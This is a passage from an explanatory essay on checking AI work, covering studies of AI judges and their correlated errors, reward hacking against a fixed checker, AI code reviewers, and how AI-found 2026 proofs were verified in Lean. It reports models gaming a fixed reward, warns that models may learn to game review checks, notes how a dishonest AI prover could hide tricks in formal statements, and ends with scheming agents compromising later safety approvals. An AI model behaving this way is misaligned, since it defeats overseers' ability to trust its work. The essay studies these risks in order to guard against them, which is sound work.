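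The share of correct verdicts is a poor substitute for this number. In the example, the checker gives 74 correct verdicts out of 100. A stronger model might answer 90 questions out of 100 correctly, and a checker might accept 88 of those answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. This checker gives 89 correct verdicts, but only 88 of the 97 answers it accepts are right. That is 90.7%, so using the checker raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore recommend judging a checker by the gain.

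*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for how much worse an imperfect checker does than a perfect one. In the first example, a perfect checker would always find a right answer among the 100, while picking an accepted answer at random succeeds 64% of the time, so the gap would be 36 points. A large gap in this sense is a bad sign, whereas in Song and colleagues' sense it is a good one.

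### Where the gap appears and where it doesn't

Song and colleagues' results for the Qwen-2 family of models show how much the gap depends on the task and the model. The trivia questions come from a standard collection, and the Sudoku puzzles have four rows and four columns.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
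| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Checking nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on Sudoku, as the theory of certificates would suggest. But the smaller models gained nothing, because even an easy check takes some ability to reason. No model gained much on trivia, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its own guess against.

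These models date from 2024 or before, and results for newer ones are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and found that models gained least from checking their own answers, even when they were good at solving the problems. They suggest that newer models already check themselves while they answer. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. So a model with a small gap isn't necessarily bad at checking, since it may have already checked its work while answering.

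Tasks in mathematics and logic gained more from checking than tasks that depend on knowledge did. Matrix multiplication was an exception. Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, but it saves little work on matrices small enough for a model to multiply in writing, and the models may not have used it.

### Facts that a model can confirm but not state

Models can sometimes confirm facts they can't state, despite what the trivia results might suggest. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that this depends on how often a model has seen the fact. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and with enough further training most of them could do both. When the models were then trained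 on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the old ones much faster than the ability to confirm them.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the same happens with real facts by asking commercial models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They couldn't count how often each fact had appeared in training, so they compared topics and years that the web covers more or less heavily. The models could neither state nor confirm the most obscure facts. They could confirm better-covered facts but often not state them, and they could do both for the best-covered ones. Letting the models reason for longer didn't close the gap.

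Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a basketball game from 2013, and Alice is right. GPT-5.4 could state the score of such games 50% of the time. When asked to check a proposed score, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If Judy asks it about each claim separately, and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's score with probability $0.80 \times 0.88$, or about 70%, and only Bob's with probability $0.20 \times 0.12$, or 2.4%. In the remaining 27% of cases, it accepts both or neither. So when it accepts only one score, that score is right about 97% of the time.

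This is much better than the trivia results above, probably in part because the wrong score comes from Bob rather than the model. Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own mistakes, and whatever led a model to make a mistake could also lead it to accept that mistake. Judy's method also works only if Alice or Bob is right. If both are wrong, the model will still accept one of their scores fairly often.

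When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an outdated one, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed both as true. If a judge asks such a model whether an outdated claim is true, it may well say yes.

### When checking goes worse than producing

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) described the opposite worry. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks. On 10 of them, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. This doesn't show that the models checked worse than they produced, since the comparison was with people. The effect of difficulty is more relevant today, because a gap between checking and producing that is measured with obvious mistakes may not hold for subtle ones. GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the alternatives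 were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

Newer AI judges still almost always miss some subtle mistakes. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), researchers planted a wrong number partway through solutions to mathematics problems, and every judge accepted between 86% and 100% of these solutions. Asking a judge three times and requiring three approvals is stricter than requiring a single approval, but it also increased the share of unedited solutions that two of the judges rejected, by 7 and 18 percentage points.

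At least one study has reported a real reversal. In that study, which *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses, models were better at writing the condition a software test should check than at deciding whether others' conditions were correct. The tasks weren't quite comparable, since a model that writes its own condition can choose an easy one.

### Do the checker and the producer make the same mistakes?

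A model that has learned something false will probably write it and then approve it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Even after adjusting for how often each model accepted answers and how hard the mistakes were to spot, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

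Related models have a milder form of the same problem. Lu and colleagues found that the more a checker's own solutions resembled the producer's, the more wrong answers it accepted, and that checkers from a different family usually helped most. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when one model graded others against its own answers, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong wherever its own were wrong. This matters for claim (c), that a weaker judge can check a stronger expert, because a judge that grades this way can't recognize an expert who knows better.

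Does the checker have to be stronger than the producer? In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how improbable the words of that answer were according to a second model. They scored this signal by the chance that it was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, where guessing gives 0.5.

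On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the average score was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A more accurate checker didn't do noticeably better. Qwen-7B scored 0.90 when it checked OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family, and 0.84 when it checked the much smaller Qwen-0.5B. A more accurate checker did help on open-ended trivia, where pairs with a large difference in accuracy averaged 0.78 and pairs with a small difference averaged 0.59.

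Models of the same size can still differ in ability, though. Qwen-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo-7B only 56%. None of the checkers was less accurate than the model it checked, so the experiment doesn't test claim (c). Comparing the two models' answers worked well on school mathematics, scoring 0.90 against about 0.62 for the signal that takes less compute, but it requires the checker to solve the problem itself.

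### Would more judges help?

Combining several checkers can help a lot. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a collection of judges and scoring models, none with more than 72 billion parameters, to choose among a 70-billion-parameter model's repeated answers. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, about as often as those of o3-mini, a much stronger model at the time. Their method gives better judges more weight. It estimates which judges are better mostly from their agreement with each other, and it assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent when right and wrong answers are considered separately.

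If judges share blind spots, adding more of them can increase the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose half of all wrong answers are clumsy and half are convincing, and each judge has a 10% chance of accepting a clumsy one and a 60% chance of accepting a convincing one. A single judge accepts 35% of wrong answers. A majority vote of eleven judges rejects almost all the clumsy ones but accepts 75% of the convincing ones, so it accepts 38% overall. With more judges, the figure approaches 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports the same effect with real AI judges and warns against assuming that a majority converges on the truth.

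The best models from different companies may share fewer blind spots. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 check AI agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their mistakes overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for programming. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, treating optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. But a low overlap doesn't show that mistakes are independent, because models that seldom err would rarely make the same mistakes by chance. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each over 90% accurate on share prices, were wrong on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

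The mistakes also get harder to find as the producers improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 producers with 15 checkers and found that weak producers often contradict themselves, which makes their wrong answers easy to reject. Stronger producers contradict themselves less. So a developer who measured a checker's error rate on last year's model can't assume the same rate for this year's.

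### Choosing the best answer with an imperfect score

Many checkers give scores instead of verdicts, and the user keeps the answer with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what a mediocre score is worth under a simple assumption. Let $G$ be an answer's true quality and $P$ its score, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Then

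$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is the part of quality that has nothing to do with the score. If we pick the answer with the highest score, $Z$ is still zero on average, so the expected quality is

$$\rho \times \text{(the expected highest score)}.$$

The best of 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. Choosing the answer with the highest score gives this full gain if the score is perfect, but only half of it, 1.25 standard deviations, if $\rho = 0.5$. With a perfect score, choosing from just six answers would give about the same 1.25.

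Real scores can do worse than this. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiments with small artificial programs, a score with a correlation of about 0.5 picked programs only 32% as good as the best of the 4,096 available. Its errors were systematic because it gave programs too many points for some features. The more programs there were to choose from, the more the top scores went to programs with those features.

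In another experiment, AI judges scored Python programs without running them. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two attempts, its picks were 84% as good as the best available, as measured by tests. With 32 attempts, the figure fell to 73%. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell only from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. The quality of a better judge's picks therefore seems to decline less as the number of attempts grows.

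### Why training against a fixed checker is worse

In the normal model, a bad score wastes effort but never does harm. Even with $\rho = 0$, the user gets an average answer. Selection only chooses among answers the AI would have given anyway, whereas training changes which answers it gives. If a rare, strange kind of answer gets a high score by mistake, training makes it common, and a correlation measured on the old answers gives no information about the new ones.

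Reddy and Karmakar demonstrated this by training a small model to write Python programs. The checker was a simple formula that predicted from a program's surface features whether it would pass its tests. In one run the formula stayed fixed. In two others, they refitted it every 25 steps on a tenth of the latest programs, using real test results in one run and an AI judge's estimates in the other. A fourth run used the tests themselves as the reward. The table shows the averages at the end of 400 steps.

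| Source of the reward | Reward the model received | Reward it would have earned from real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checker | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Checker updated with an AI judge's estimates | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Checker updated with test results | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| The tests themselves | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The model with the fixed checker received the highest rewards but wrote the worst programs. Its performance on real tests reached 0.62 partway through training, but by the end it was writing fragments of about 17 tokens. The AI judge's estimates helped less than test results because they were off by 0.32 on average.

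These results come from a single run of each kind, with a deliberately crude checker. Performance also fell from its peak when the reward came from the tests themselves (0.69 to 0.46), so the checker didn't cause the whole decline. But Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, whom Reddy and Karmakar cite, had already found that optimizing against a fixed learned score first improves true quality and then reduces it. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained to convince an AI judge followed the same pattern when it had no opponent.

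The remedy requires somebody to keep finding out which answers are really right, at least for a sample. That is easy for programs with good tests, but hard or impossible for many of the questions where Judy most needs help.

### Critics for human judges

An AI model can point out possible flaws and leave the verdict to Judy, who then only has to check whether they are real.

An early OpenAI paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), also measured how much of what a model can detect ends up in its critiques. It compared the average quality of a model's answers with the quality of the answer that the model itself scored highest, and with that of the answer that had the least severe critique. If the model's scores pick better answers than its critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into words, and Judy can't use those. On simple tasks the critiques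 picked better answers than the scores did, but they had an advantage, because a person had checked whether each critique was valid.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Their main fault was reporting bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, roughly as one would hope if the person rejects objections that don't hold up.

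OpenAI has since put AI review into everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to AI systems writing more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. She presented this as scalable oversight in practice. That is hard to reconcile with Bodkin and colleagues' statement that no leading developer has a documented oversight protocol in production, unless ordinary review doesn't count as a protocol.

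Positive reactions don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The same model also wrote and reviewed the code, and shared mistakes are most likely in that case. Giving the reviewer the whole codebase instead of just the changed lines helped, so a reviewer can partly make up for its similarity to the writer by looking at more than the writer did. Trębacz also warned that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

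In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant helped people check facts more accurately, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

As models improve, human judges may have less to add. Jain and colleagues found that combining human and AI ratings, based on how confident the AI was, worked better than using either alone. But in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a similar combination was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, whose answers were chosen by a vote over 20 answers from GPT-5-mini. The AI was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of the items, so even knowing which to believe every time would have added at most 8.9 points.

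### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, has proposed a rule that makes checking central to what AI will be able to do. "Verifier's law", as Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls it, states that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. By easy to check he means that:

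- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the check closely tracks real quality
- the check can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them

Wei introduces the rule through claim (a), with examples like Sudoku, but his conditions are about claim (b), that checking is easy in absolute terms. In one of his own examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, so there is no asymmetry. But a computer can check the sum instantly, and the task would be good for training. A task can also have a large asymmetry and still be useless for training because both producing and checking take years.

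The hardest condition to establish is that the check tracks quality. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, though it took teams of engineers years to build. A layperson can see whether photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords, a hidden fault like the desk chair's. The fixed checker above tracked quality reasonably well until a model trained against it. A check used for training has to keep tracking quality even when training rewards the model for getting around it, which comes close to claim (c). Programs that check formal proofs meet this standard for the statements they cover, but few other checks do.

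Wei gives examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The law seems to fit the diet example, since nobody can run thousands of such trials to train a model, but it fits essays less well. AI models learned to write fluent essays from human writing and people's ratings, without any quick and exact check. They became good at the qualities readers notice, but their accuracy improved much less reliably, which is about what one would expect from training on approval.

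People usually don't all agree on how good an argument is. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models choose the better of two arguments on the same topic. The best model agreed moderately with human choices (kappa 0.49). The models rarely changed their verdicts when asked again, so the disagreement wasn't mainly random. But only one person had judged each pair, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed, and the best model may already be close to the highest agreement possible.

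People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Wei's examples are answer keys and software tests, which people write once and can then use to check any number of solutions. For open-ended tasks, Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out that an answer may have to meet so many unstated requirements that checking them all is impractical. They propose training the model together with an adversarial critic. Like Bob in a debate, a good critic saves the judge from checking everything, but it can only help with flaws that somebody can confirm. For example, it can't confirm in an afternoon how the bison and broccoli will affect a person's heart in twenty years.

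## What did it take to check the AI-written proofs of 2026?

Nobody has to wait twenty years to find out whether a mathematical proof is right. The claim is exact, and if somebody writes the proof formally, a computer can check every step. In 2026 AI models settled a series of problems on which mathematicians had been stuck for decades, so mathematicians had to judge arguments that they hadn't been able to make. This table shows what is public about six of these results:

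| Result | Finding it | Length | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture is false (May) | Two weeks at most | Hundreds of pages of model reasoning, later about four pages | Nine mathematicians, within weeks |
| Jacobian conjecture is false (July) | Not published | One formula | Several computer programs, the same day |
| No Landau–Siegel zeros (October) | About three hours of computing, if typical of its batch | 9 pages | One mathematician, line by line, within ten days |
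| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (October) | 14 million tokens for one of two models | A paper and a Lean proof from each company | Lean, within ten days; three human reviewers still at work after a month |
| Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | 41 days | Over 250,000 pages in ordinary prose | Lean, confirmed by others the day after release |
| VP ≠ VNP (November) | Not published | 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean; 30 pages and 440,000 lines | Lean, before release |

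### Proofs that a person can read

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a few numbers into equally many new ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks small volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse, so it never sends two different points to the same place. On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. It sends $(x, y, z)$ to the point with these three coordinates:

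$$(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$
$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$
$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Judy can do half of the check with a pencil. The point $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ goes to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. For the point $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, so the first coordinate is

$$-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14,$$

and the other two are 0 again. Two different points therefore go to the same place.

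She also has to confirm that the determinant is $-2$ everywhere. A computer algebra program can do this quickly. Without one, she could use a random test like those for interactive proofs. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it weren't always $-2$, the chance of getting $-2$ at a random point, with each coordinate drawn from a million values, would be at most 18 in a million. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the example in Isabelle, a program for formal proofs similar to Lean. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement, and they note that Lean checks also appeared that day.

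The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant of such a map could have over a thousand coefficients besides its constant term, and all of them must be zero. (His post gives the number as 1,299, but his formula gives 1,329.) Three polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

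The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took more expertise to check. The conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946, is about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI gave the problem to an internal model about two weeks before the announcement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, and the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. Nine mathematicians then wrote what they describe as a "short, digested, human-verified version". In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, the proof and an overview take up about four pages. The nine found that the argument depends on ideas from other mathematicians' earlier work, which presumably made it easier for specialists to check.

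The Landau–Siegel proof allows the best comparison of finding and checking. Number theorists use L-functions to study how the primes divide among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … and 3, 7, 11, 15, …. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a point very close to 1 where such a function equals zero. If one existed, some sequences would contain far more primes than others, up to a very large size. OpenAI's proof that there are no such zeros is dated October 1. The press reported that it was 8 pages long, but Kerr (2026) lists it as 9 pages in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*.

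Ten days later, William Banks had written out every step in a 19-page paper. If such a zero existed, a certain nonzero whole number would be divisible by high powers of many primes, so its logarithm would have to be at least about $S$, where $S$ is a large quantity. A separate estimate shows that the logarithm is at most about $\tfrac{13}{16}S$, which is a contradiction.

Banks (2026) describes his method in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*. He studied the manuscript, used Claude to produce a report and an expanded draft, and then rewrote the argument line by line until he had verified all of it himself. He also worked out numerical values for the constants, which OpenAI's proof had not given.

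Kerr saw a draft of this paper and found a shorter proof, replacing the most technical part with the pigeonhole principle (if there are more letters than pigeonholes, two letters share one) and a theorem from 1981. His version is 6 pages long, and a later one by Ben Green is 5, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) lists several more write-ups in its references. They share OpenAI's main idea, so they aren't fully independent, but a mistake in one technical step would be unlikely to appear in all of them.

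Claim (a), that checking takes less than producing for the same person, clearly holds. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for decades, and one of them checked it in days. But the AI model may well have found the proof faster than a person could check it. The proof was part of a batch of 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. That average doesn't show how long this proof took, and OpenAI's model had failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried.

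The batch also shows why people still had to check. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, the author of a proof first writes the theorem in a formal language and then gives the steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms (basic assumptions) and the earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on why anybody chose a step, and the same rules apply whether the proof comes from an honest mathematician or a hostile AI model. Judy can therefore accept a proof much longer than she could read, if she trusts the kernel and her computer.

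Someone checking a Lean proof still has to know what the theorem means. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so by convention $3 - 5$ is 0. The formula $(a-b)+b=a$ therefore fails for $a=3$ and $b=5$, where the left side is 5, even though it looks obviously true. An author who overlooks such conventions can prove something other than what they intended.

Definitions matter even more for a theorem about running times. If someone defined a "step" so loosely that a program could try every assignment of a satisfiability problem in one step, the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be trivially false. Lean would accept the proof because every deduction would be valid, but the theorem would not apply to real computers.

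An author can also add an axiom that amounts to the desired conclusion. A tool called comparator guards against this by checking that the proof in one file establishes the exact statement in a separate, trusted file without unapproved axioms. Anthropic used it in August for an earlier result about the function in the Riemann hypothesis, while two of its mathematicians examined the ideas. But comparator can't detect a wrong statement in the trusted file. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) cites Lean's guidance, which treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of its theorem as separate questions.

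### Does the formal statement match the claim?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how much work it can take to answer that second question. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both refuted the hypothesis on October 16, and Anthropic's did so with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies published a paper and a Lean proof on October 26.

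OpenAI's Lean theorem gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, with $(\log\log n)^2$ in the exponent where the paper has $\log\log n$:

$$2^{O(n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This exponent still grows more slowly than $n$, so the weaker bound also refutes the hypothesis. If the hidden constants are 1 and logarithms are base 2, the paper's exponent is 2% of $n$ when $\log n$ is a million, and the Lean theorem's is 40%. When $\log n$ is ten billion, the percentages fall to 0.03% and 1.1%.

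Szeider examined the Lean statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly states the intended result, for the weaker but still sufficient bound. He said explicitly that he was not judging the proof. This was sensible, because Lean can check the deductions but a person has to read the statement.

A second mismatch concerned the definition of a step. Both Lean proofs measured time on a simple theoretical machine, while the papers used a model closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher working with Claude, noticed this on October 26 and on November 6 reported computer-checked arguments connecting the two models for both companies' results. The mismatch was very unlikely to undermine the refutation of the hypothesis, because translating a program between such machines slows it by at most a polynomial factor.

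Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper, and other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, which matters for the comparison because Lean checks only the steps of the proof. Anthropic warns in its notes, quoted by Novaknown, that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". The company kept the file with the statement short so that a person could read it. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' statements but didn't compare them with the papers.

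That comparison seems less important than it sounds. To learn whether the hypothesis is false, Judy has to compare the Lean statement with the hypothesis, and she can ignore the paper. She needs the paper if she wants to rely on a result found only there, such as OpenAI's sharper bound. But even after Toledo's work, whether the formal definition matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem", as he writes in his notes.

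Reading the whole argument takes people much longer. OpenAI recruited the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who together had proposed the hypothesis. By November 28 they hadn't issued a report. Human review was also slow and sometimes unreliable before AI. László Babai's fast method for deciding whether two networks of dots and lines are the same stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, which Babai then repaired.

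In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass found an 18-page elementary refutation of ETH. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore constructions, but credit the main ideas to themselves. Their proof makes the result much easier for people to confirm.

### Proofs too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. The hypothesis fits on one line:

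$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0 \text{ and } s \neq -2, -4, -6, \ldots, \text{ then the real part of } s \text{ is } \tfrac12.$$

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof from October 6 to November 16, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). On November 20 Alpöge published it only as Lean files. He later had it written out in ordinary prose, which took more than 250,000 pages. Reading those at 20 pages an hour would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

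The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, jointly announced that they had verified the proof. They could do this quickly because they didn't have to follow the argument. Mathlib also contained a formal statement of the hypothesis before anybody had proved it, so checkers could compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement that nobody had written to suit it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs that VP ≠ VNP appeared within four hours of each other on November 23. Anthropic's has about 1,000 lines of Lean for each page of its paper, and OpenAI's has almost 15,000. Judy doesn't need to care about this difference, since a computer checks the lines. Aaronson considers this kind of certification well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper.

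According to 新智元, OpenAI's Lean files cover only the part of its paper about exact computations. The paper also proves a stronger result, a bound for computations that approximate the desired result as closely as one likes. VP ≠ VNP needs only the exact version, but a reader who wants the stronger result has to check that part some other way.

For results like these, claim (c), that a weak judge can check a stronger and possibly dishonest expert, almost fully holds. A dishonest expert has to find a bug in the software or hide the trick in the statement or its definitions. It therefore helps especially if the statement is short and somebody else wrote it first.

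### Confirming a proof and understanding it

A person can be sure that a theorem is true without understanding why. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three results from November in order of how "digested" they are. The first, about the equations for fluids without friction, has a proof that people can read. The second, about fluids with friction, has a clear overall strategy but needs a properly written proof. The third is Alpöge's, which also covers a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis. All three came with Lean proofs, so the order reflects how well people understand the arguments rather than how sure they can be of the theorems.

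Even the Jacobian counterexample, which anyone with a computer can confirm in seconds, needed a separate explanation. Tao describes how it arises from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$, so there are three ways to split it into a linear and a quadratic part:

$$L_1 \cdot (L_2L_3), \qquad L_2 \cdot (L_1L_3), \qquad L_3 \cdot (L_1L_2).$$

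Three inputs therefore give the same output, as they do in Alpöge's example. This makes the counterexample much less mysterious. But the explanation also requires a certain curved space to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao could confirm this by calculation without finding a fully satisfactory geometric reason.

Readers understand a proof sooner when it uses methods they know. OpenAI's October batch included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. Number theorists had worked through the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof relied partly on techniques pioneered by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who were both among the people studying it. Few proofs in the batch got that much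 attention. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited volunteers to rewrite OpenAI's papers because the papers can be hard to understand and lack citations.

Some researchers now start with an AI model's argument and make it readable before they publish. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the links that connect all the points of a network with the smallest total weight. The problem had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had carefully verified the argument and then simplified it.

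Judy doesn't need to understand a proof to accept its theorem, but mathematicians usually want to know more than whether the theorem is true. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that the real goal was understanding, and that proofs become a less valuable proxy for it when machines can produce them without understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for explanations that make a result feel motivated.

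Understanding also has practical uses. Banks needed it to calculate the constants, and Kerr needed it to see which part of the argument he could replace. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) suggests a way to compare the proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros. Exactly nine whole numbers, ranging from 1 to 163, have a certain property related to unique factorization. Each new proof should give an upper limit on how large a tenth could be, without using the known proof that there is none. Earlier methods gave limits of $e^{7000}$ and later $e^{55}$. Tao wants AI to do the calculations because they are tedious for people. The resulting limits would show how strong each version of the argument is.

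### Why mathematics is the favourable case

Everything needed to check a proof is in the definitions, the axioms and the steps, so checking it doesn't depend on an oracle such as a lawyer's opinion or a drug trial. One wrong step can ruin a proof of any length. This fragility makes spot checks nearly useless and causes trouble for debate, but it is harmless when a program can check every step with little compute.

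The problems also made checking easier, because mathematicians had stated most of them precisely long before AI solved them and had argued for decades about what the definitions should be. A famous conjecture also attracts many capable volunteers. Toledo and Busnello examined the formal statements about the Exponential Time Hypothesis without being asked, but few people would do this for every result in a batch of 372. When Leech and colleagues wrote about that batch, nobody had yet confirmed that its Lean statements matched the original problems.

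So even here, people still had to decide whether a formal statement expressed the claim they cared about, which computers couldn't do for them. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to compare one line and its definitions with a problem that mathematicians had known for 167 years, but nobody has a comparable formal statement of the claim that an AI system is safe.

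## Can humans check AI work on alignment and other open-ended questions?

Lean can't check the claim that an AI system is safe, so people have to judge the evidence themselves. There may soon be far more of it, because some researchers want AI systems to do most of the work of making later systems safe. In *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in March 2022, Leike called this goal a "minimal viable product" for alignment. People would only have to build an AI system that is good at alignment research and check what it produces, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves.

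Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a version in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next:

1. People confirm that the first agents aren't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. These agents and human researchers study the next, more capable agents.
3. They combine the results into one estimate of the probability that the next agents aren't scheming.
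4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys those agents, which then help to assess the generation after them.

People do a smaller share of the research with each round, so more depends on how well they check it. If they mistakenly approve scheming agents, those agents would then help assess their successors, which could compromise every later approval.

### Why Leike expects checking to work

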